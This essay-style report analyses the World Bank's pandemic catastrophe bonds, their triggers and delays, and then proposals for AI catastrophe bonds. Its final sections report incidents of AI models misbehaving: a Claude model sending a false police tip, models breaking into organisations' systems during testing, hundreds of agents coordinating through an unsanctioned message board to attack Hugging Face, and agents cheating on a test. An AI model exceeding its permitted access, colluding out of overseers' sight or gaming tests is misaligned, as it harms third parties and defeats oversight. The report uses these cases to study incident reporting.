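On size alone, Jonas and Summers have the stronger argument. On 3 March 2020 the Bank announced up to $14 billion for COVID-19, and it later said it could deploy up to $160 billion over 15 months, according to Bretton Woods Project. The PEF payout was 1.4% of the first sum and about 0.1% of the second. In Congo, the Bank released more than $410 million for Ebola from sources other than the bonds, according to Alliance magazine. Ritchie and Plant add that in eight of the previous nine years, the Bank's yearly disbursements had changed by more than the PEF's entire cover.

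Speed is a better argument for the PEF, at least on the Bank's past record. Clarke reports that over the previous decade the Bank's Crisis Response Window took an average of 398 days from the start of a crisis to make its first payment. Even if the money already existed, as Jonas points out, a country could wait a year for it. In COVID-19, however, the Bank approved its first emergency operations on 2 April, 93 days after the start of the outbreak as defined for the bonds. The first insurance money did not reach the PEF until day 115. Approval comes before payment, so a fair test would compare the dates on which the same countries received money from each source.

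Alternatively, donors could have put their premiums into a plain emergency fund. Every dollar would have been available for outbreaks, compared with an expected 59 cents of each dollar through the insurance. But after one year the fund would have held about $36 million, while the insurance could pay as much as $425 million from the start. The Bank could have closed that gap by borrowing, as Jonas says. It is less clear whether donors would have paid into such a fund. Clarke and Meusz say donors prefer visible needs to disasters that may never happen, and call raising $114.5 million for the insurance "no small feat". The donors' failure to keep refilling the PEF's own cash window supports this view.

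The anthropologist Jenna Marie Randolph did fieldwork at the World Bank in Washington and among frontline health services in Senegal for research that included her doctoral thesis, *The Financialization of Pandemic Risk* (2024). In an article on the same case, she argues that death counts lag behind the spread of a disease, so money tied to them arrives too late for containment. She also finds that the incentives created by financial triggers clashed with local social obligations and with what administrators in Senegal could manage. She concludes that applying catastrophe bonds to public health was "technically and ethically flawed".

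The timing argument fits what happened in 2020. The findings from Senegal are closer to Jonas's complaint that countries were not ready to use the money, but they cover only one of the 64 countries that received grants. Records of what each government bought, and when, would be better evidence.

### A hedge that fell with the market

In the World Bank's 2017 announcement of the bond sale, the head of the broker Guy Carpenter called the bonds "a non-correlating class of risk". But COVID-19 hit stock markets too, and the bonds lost value along with much else that their holders owned. Jonas saw this as a basic flaw, since any outbreak serious enough to trigger the bonds would probably also hurt markets.

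That is true of influenza and coronaviruses, but much less so of the other diseases. Lassa fever in Nigeria was unlikely to move markets, and an Ebola payout for Congo would have been the kind of loss, independent of markets, that investors had agreed to bear. Schmelzer said Plenum would probably have bought a new series that excluded COVID-19. Separate bonds for regional epidemics and global pandemics would show how much extra investors charge for the link to the market.

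The link also makes the cover more useful to the people it protects, because a pandemic that hurts investors also strains donors' budgets. Clarke points out that the United States suspended its contributions to WHO during COVID-19. Investors have already handed over the bond money, so its release does not depend on a new political decision.

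## How to set triggers for new and fast-moving hazards, including AI incidents

Money that moves without a new political decision moves on a rule, and somebody has to write that rule years before the disaster. Madhav and colleagues list five qualities a good trigger needs:

- **Simple:** the parties can tell roughly when it will pay.
- **Transparent:** they all have the same data and can see the calculation.
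- **Objective:** it rests on things people can measure reliably.
- **Verifiable:** an outsider can check the result.
- **Preagreed:** nobody negotiates the terms during the crisis.

Madhav and co-authors think the PEF fell short mainly on simplicity, transparency and ease of verification. The growth test was the worst part, because outsiders could not easily get the documentation and data needed to repeat it. Madhav had written for AIR, so the criticism is not hostile.

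### A simple number

One remedy for late payouts is a trigger with fewer conditions. If the PEF had kept its death thresholds and its requirement of 20 deaths in a second country, but dropped the twelve-week wait and the growth test, COVID-19 would have met the trigger around the end of February 2020, about seven weeks before AIR's positive finding. Ebola in Congo would still not have met it because of the second-country condition. If that condition had been dropped too, Class B would have started paying for Ebola in December 2018. Removing each condition would also have raised the price of the cover.

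A simple rule still carries basis risk. It can produce a false negative (heavy losses and no payout) or a false positive (a payout larger than the loss). Madhav and colleagues imagine a policy that pays when Nipah virus has killed 20 people in South Asia. Forty people in Bangladesh fall ill, and within three weeks 20 have recovered and 19 have died. The last patient dies a week later, which triggers the payout just as the outbreak ends. Investors may feel cheated, but the government still has to pay for the response and watch for new cases.

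The usual protection against false negatives is a pot of discretionary money, like the PEF's cash window. Madhav and colleagues know of no scheme with an equivalent for false positives. They suggest moving unspent money from a mistaken payout into the cash window, where it could fund responses to outbreaks that the trigger misses, but they expect this to be hard to run and hard to win political support for.

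They also warn against building a trigger for the most recent disaster, which they compare to preparing to fight the last war. Designers should test a draft against past outbreaks, then against simulated ones that differ from them. The PEF did reasonably well here, because it covered diseases such as Rift Valley fever that had never caused a large emergency. Its second-country condition seems to have been designed with less foresight. It suited the West African epidemic but blocked payment for the next big Ebola outbreak. Madhav and colleagues don't describe this as fighting the last war. They think critics should have debated the choice to insure only multi-country epidemics, not the trigger.

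### An official declaration

A trigger based on WHO declaring a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC) needs no death threshold, and the experts involved can consider early evidence that is too thin for a formula. But they can also consider politics, and Madhav and colleagues cite research that found WHO's emergency committees applied their criteria inconsistently. Modellers struggle to estimate the probability of a declaration, so investors are likely to demand a higher return.

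The prospect of a payout could also influence the declaration, especially if the agency that makes it would receive some of the money. WHO was eligible for PEF grants, so a PHEIC trigger would have put it in this position.

A declaration can also come late. WHO declared a PHEIC for COVID-19 on day 30, but the Congo Ebola outbreak began in August 2018 and WHO did not declare a PHEIC for it until July 2019.

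### A committee with cash

Two newer schemes start from WHO's judgement and then leave the decision to a committee. The Pandemic Fund, whose secretariat is at the World Bank, makes grants to low- and middle-income countries for outbreak preparedness. Under the Pandemic Fund's *Emergency Financing Procedures* (2025), a PHEIC is the main trigger for its board to consider emergency money, but nothing follows automatically. The deadlines for a project already under way are:

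| Step | Time allowed | Weeks since the PHEIC |
|---|---|---|
| Board holds an emergency meeting | 3 weeks | 3 |
| Secretariat meets the affected projects | 1 week | 4 |
| Project requests a change of plan | 2 weeks | 6 |
| Fund decides on a minor change | 1 week | 7 |
| Fund decides on a major change | 2 weeks | 8 |

Adding an emergency component to a project counts as a major change, so eight weeks is the more realistic total. If these procedures had existed in 2020, decisions on COVID-19 could have come by about day 86, three weeks before AIR found that the conditions for a PEF payout had been met.

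That comparison makes the Pandemic Fund look better than it is, because its fast process mostly lets projects redirect grants they have already won but not yet spent. If the fund is holding a round of applications, the board can also fast-track proposals from affected countries and may add money. A country with neither a project nor a pending proposal gets nothing by this route. Even a country with a project cannot count on the money, since the board may decline or may postpone its decision to a second meeting.

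Gavi, the alliance that pays for vaccines in poorer countries, set up a $500 million First Response Fund in June 2024. That is more than the PEF's entire insurance window, and Gavi plans to use it within days of a PHEIC or a declared pandemic. Madhav and colleagues report that 80% is for buying vaccines against diseases for which Gavi has no programme, before anyone knows whether the vaccines will be needed or will work. Gavi can spend the other 20% on outbreaks that WHO has graded as serious, or on protecting routine vaccination when an outbreak disrupts it.

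A Gavi committee makes the final decision. It can respond to a disease that nobody listed in advance, and it doesn't have to wait for deaths in a second country, but its decisions are harder to predict. Madhav and colleagues could not establish whether a country has to ask before the committee will meet, and they worry that governments will not know which outbreaks qualify. Gavi's fund is probably the faster of the two for vaccines, because the money is already set aside. A health ministry that needs nurses or laboratories would need another source of funding.

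### A vote of investors

In March 2020 lawyers at Brown Rudnick suggested dropping automatic triggers and letting altruistic investors vote on whether to write down their bonds, as Insurance Journal reported. A payout would then depend on investors voting for their own losses. In COVID-19, Class B holders would have been voting to give up their entire principal, which pension funds would have found very hard to justify given their duties to their members. Governments could not plan around such a vote, and modellers could not price it. The proposal might suit a charitable fund, whose investors expect to lose money, but it is hard to see what it would offer a country that needs insurance.

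### What a wait costs

The price of delay depends on how fast the harm grows. If it doubles every $T$ days, then after $t$ days it has grown by a factor of

$$2^{t/T}.$$

If a harm doubles every week, the PEF's twelve-week wait and two weeks of calculation would allow 14 doublings, so the harm would be 16,384 times its starting size by the time of the decision. A trigger that took four weeks in all would allow four doublings, a 16-fold increase. If both schemes paid the same amount, each dollar from the slower one would have to cover 1,024 times as much harm.

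Real epidemics don't keep growing at this pace, because people change their behaviour and the virus runs out of people to infect. But the pace itself is plausible. Reported COVID-19 cases in IDA countries doubled about every eight days in April 2020, and at that rate they would grow nearly 4,900-fold in 14 weeks.

During a twelve-week wait, an outbreak that doubles every six weeks will double twice, while one that doubles weekly will double twelve times. A designer could set the wait in doublings instead of weeks, though this would bring back some of the complexity that made the growth test unpopular.

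Many small outbreaks die out, and a scheme that pays early would spend some of its money on these. African Risk Capacity, an African disaster-insurance scheme, accepts this in a policy for Senegal that counts laboratory-confirmed cases of Ebola-type viruses and aims to pay near the start of an outbreak. Madhav and colleagues also discuss paying a country before the disease arrives, when its neighbour has an outbreak, but they expect donors to be reluctant while the neighbour itself is short of money.

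### Catastrophe bonds for AI

Several recent proposals would apply this kind of finance to artificial intelligence. In *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (AI Frontiers, 2026), Daniel Reti, who runs an AI-risk start-up, and Gabriel Weil, a law professor, suggest catastrophe bonds that AI developers would pay for. Each developer's coupon would include a surcharge based on an independent index of its safety practices, so companies with safer practices would pay less. Regulators could require developers to buy this cover.

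Reti and Weil consider several triggers. Basing the payout on a court award would match it well to the harm but could take years. A parametric trigger, such as an AI system gaining unauthorised access to more than a set amount of resources, would be quick, but it would require finding a measurement that reliably indicates catastrophe. The bonds could also pay when AI-related losses across the whole industry pass a threshold, which avoids arguments about whose system was at fault but weakens each company's incentive to be careful.

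They think a combination of a technical trigger and a court ruling may work best at first. A technical failure would move the investors' money into escrow, and a court would have to confirm liability before anyone received it. Victims would still wait for the court, but the escrow would stop the money from going back to investors if the bond matured during the case.

The cover would be expensive. Reti and Weil assume an expected loss of 2% a year and a coupon of 10–14%, so developers would pay $5 to $7 for each dollar of expected loss, compared with about $1.70 for the PEF. Five developers paying $10 million each would together get $350–500 million of cover, about the size of the PEF's insurance window. The 2% is Reti and Weil's own estimate and isn't based on anything comparable to AIR's million simulated outbreaks.

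Reti and Weil add that if nobody bought the bonds at plausible prices, this would suggest the risk was higher than developers or regulators had assumed. The article doesn't mention the PEF, whose history suggests that investors may also stay away, or charge more, because they cannot work out when the bond pays out.

Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* that no such market exists because "there is no accepted parametric trigger." They consider a provider's outage, the withdrawal of a faulty model and the suspension of a service, and find that none would necessarily track insured losses closely. Unlike a hurricane or a pandemic, a flaw in a widely used AI model has no obvious measure of severity independent of the insurance contract. Of six ways to cover such a flaw, they expect catastrophe bonds to be the fifth to develop, followed only by a government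 guarantee. The PEF is a discouraging precedent, because its trigger caused years of argument even though counts of cases and deaths were available.

In July 2024, a faulty update to ordinary security software from CrowdStrike crashed millions of computers. *AI Governance through Markets* (2025) cites the incident as a case of parametric triggers failing to match actual losses.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) gives catastrophe bonds a small role in insuring AI risks. These bonds supply only about 0.5% of cyber insurance cover, and selling one for AI would still require someone to assess the risk, which developers understand much better than investors. The paper puts more weight on an insurer owned jointly by the developers, with the government covering losses above a limit, as in American nuclear power. Trout works for an AI insurer and has an interest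 in the outcome, though that does little to explain the paper's doubts about bonds.

The lack of a loss history may matter less than it seems. *Insurance of Agentic AI* (Zhu, 2026) points out that cyber insurance matured before it had a long record of claims. But AI changes quickly. Trout and colleagues estimate that the length of task an AI agent can complete unaided doubles roughly every four months. At that rate, it would double nine times over a three-year bond like the PEF's, a 512-fold increase. A threshold that seemed sensible when the bond was sold could be meaningless by the time it matured. One-year bonds would limit the increase to eightfold but would require negotiating new terms every year.

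### A false tip and the missing case count

An incident from July 2026 shows that an AI trigger would have to cope with late reporting. On 18 July, a small Anthropic model, Claude Haiku 4.5, was making up and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). CBS News reported that Anthropic told the police on 7 October, 81 days later. The police called the delay, which was almost as long as the PEF's waiting period, unacceptable.

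The harm was slight, and no catastrophe bond should pay for it. The incident matters for trigger design because the outside world learned of it from the company whose model had caused it. The same was true of a more serious set of cases. Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 of its own test runs and found that its models had broken into three organisations' systems, according to Chan (2026), in *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*. Two of the three had not noticed, according to the headline of Chan's story for Fortune, *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* (2026).

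Epidemics have a similar problem, because WHO gets its figures from governments that may have reasons to under-report. But WHO has standard definitions and regular counts, and AI has nothing comparable. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, runs an AI incident monitor, but some of its summaries are AI-generated, and the OECD does not present them as its official views. A single entry, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), covers all three break-ins, so the count would be one if a trigger used entries and three if it used victims.

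A bond could make a developer's incentives worse. The developer would want to report a disaster to get the payout, but before one it might keep quiet about small incidents that could raise its safety surcharge. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, wants companies to log incidents systematically and have the most serious ones investigated, ideally by independent researchers, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Trout and colleagues would make disclosure of severe incidents compulsory and add an anonymous reporting scheme for the rest, like the one NASA runs for aviation. A reporting system of this kind probably has to be in place before investors could trust a parametric trigger.

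### Seven hundred agents and one event

The other incident was a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. About 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation from one another communicated through an unsanctioned message board, and 700 of them joined the attack, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The inquiry focused on 7–13 July, but there were also earlier incidents during training and a later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure.

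A bond's payout could depend on whether all this counts as one event. A bond might pay $20 million per event, up to $100 million. It would then pay $20 million if the whole affair is one event, $60 million if the earlier incidents, the July attack and the later compromise count as three events, and the full $100 million if each agent's intrusion counts separately. If the bond also required two separate incidents, much as the PEF required deaths in a second country, it would pay nothing if the whole affair counted as one.

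After the attacks of 11 September 2001, insurers fought over whether the two planes that hit the World Trade Center were one event or two, with billions of dollars at stake. To settle such questions, courts often look at whether losses were close in time and place, but Trout and colleagues think these tests work poorly for digital harm. They suggest that the contract specify what links losses together, for instance whether similar errors from one bad dataset count as a single loss.

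In the July case, a single event could be defined by the victim, the message board or the model. Using the model would be simplest, but three companies supply over 80% of the models that businesses use. One flaw could hurt thousands of firms, and they would all have to share the payout for a single event.

The contract would also have to specify who sets the boundaries of an incident. Ryan Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators of the July attack, notes that OpenAI defined the period that counted as the incident. The investigators worked on OpenAI's premises for six days, and OpenAI could redact what they published, though METR says it removed nothing important to the conclusions except where noted. For COVID-19, the PEF at least had an independent calculation agent and a start date tied to a report to WHO.

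The report appeared on 27 August, 45 days after the period it covered. The agents had taken less than four hours to develop a way to cheat on their test. Even a trigger that takes four weeks would be too slow for containment, and a growth condition would be counterproductive, because a week-long attack stops growing before anyone can measure it. Money helps contain an outbreak because it pays for nurses, laboratories and protective equipment, but containing an AI agent mostly requires someone who knows that something is wrong and has the authority to cut off the agent's access.

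A later payout could still fund repairs and compensate victims. Accuracy matters more than speed for those purposes, so court awards or proven losses would be a better basis for payment than a parametric trigger. Speed matters more when a widespread attack leaves hospitals or small towns needing technical help within days. A modest cash fund with a standing committee and published criteria would meet that need better than a bond. This is an inference from the PEF, whose cash window paid for the Ebola response in Congo when its insurance did not.
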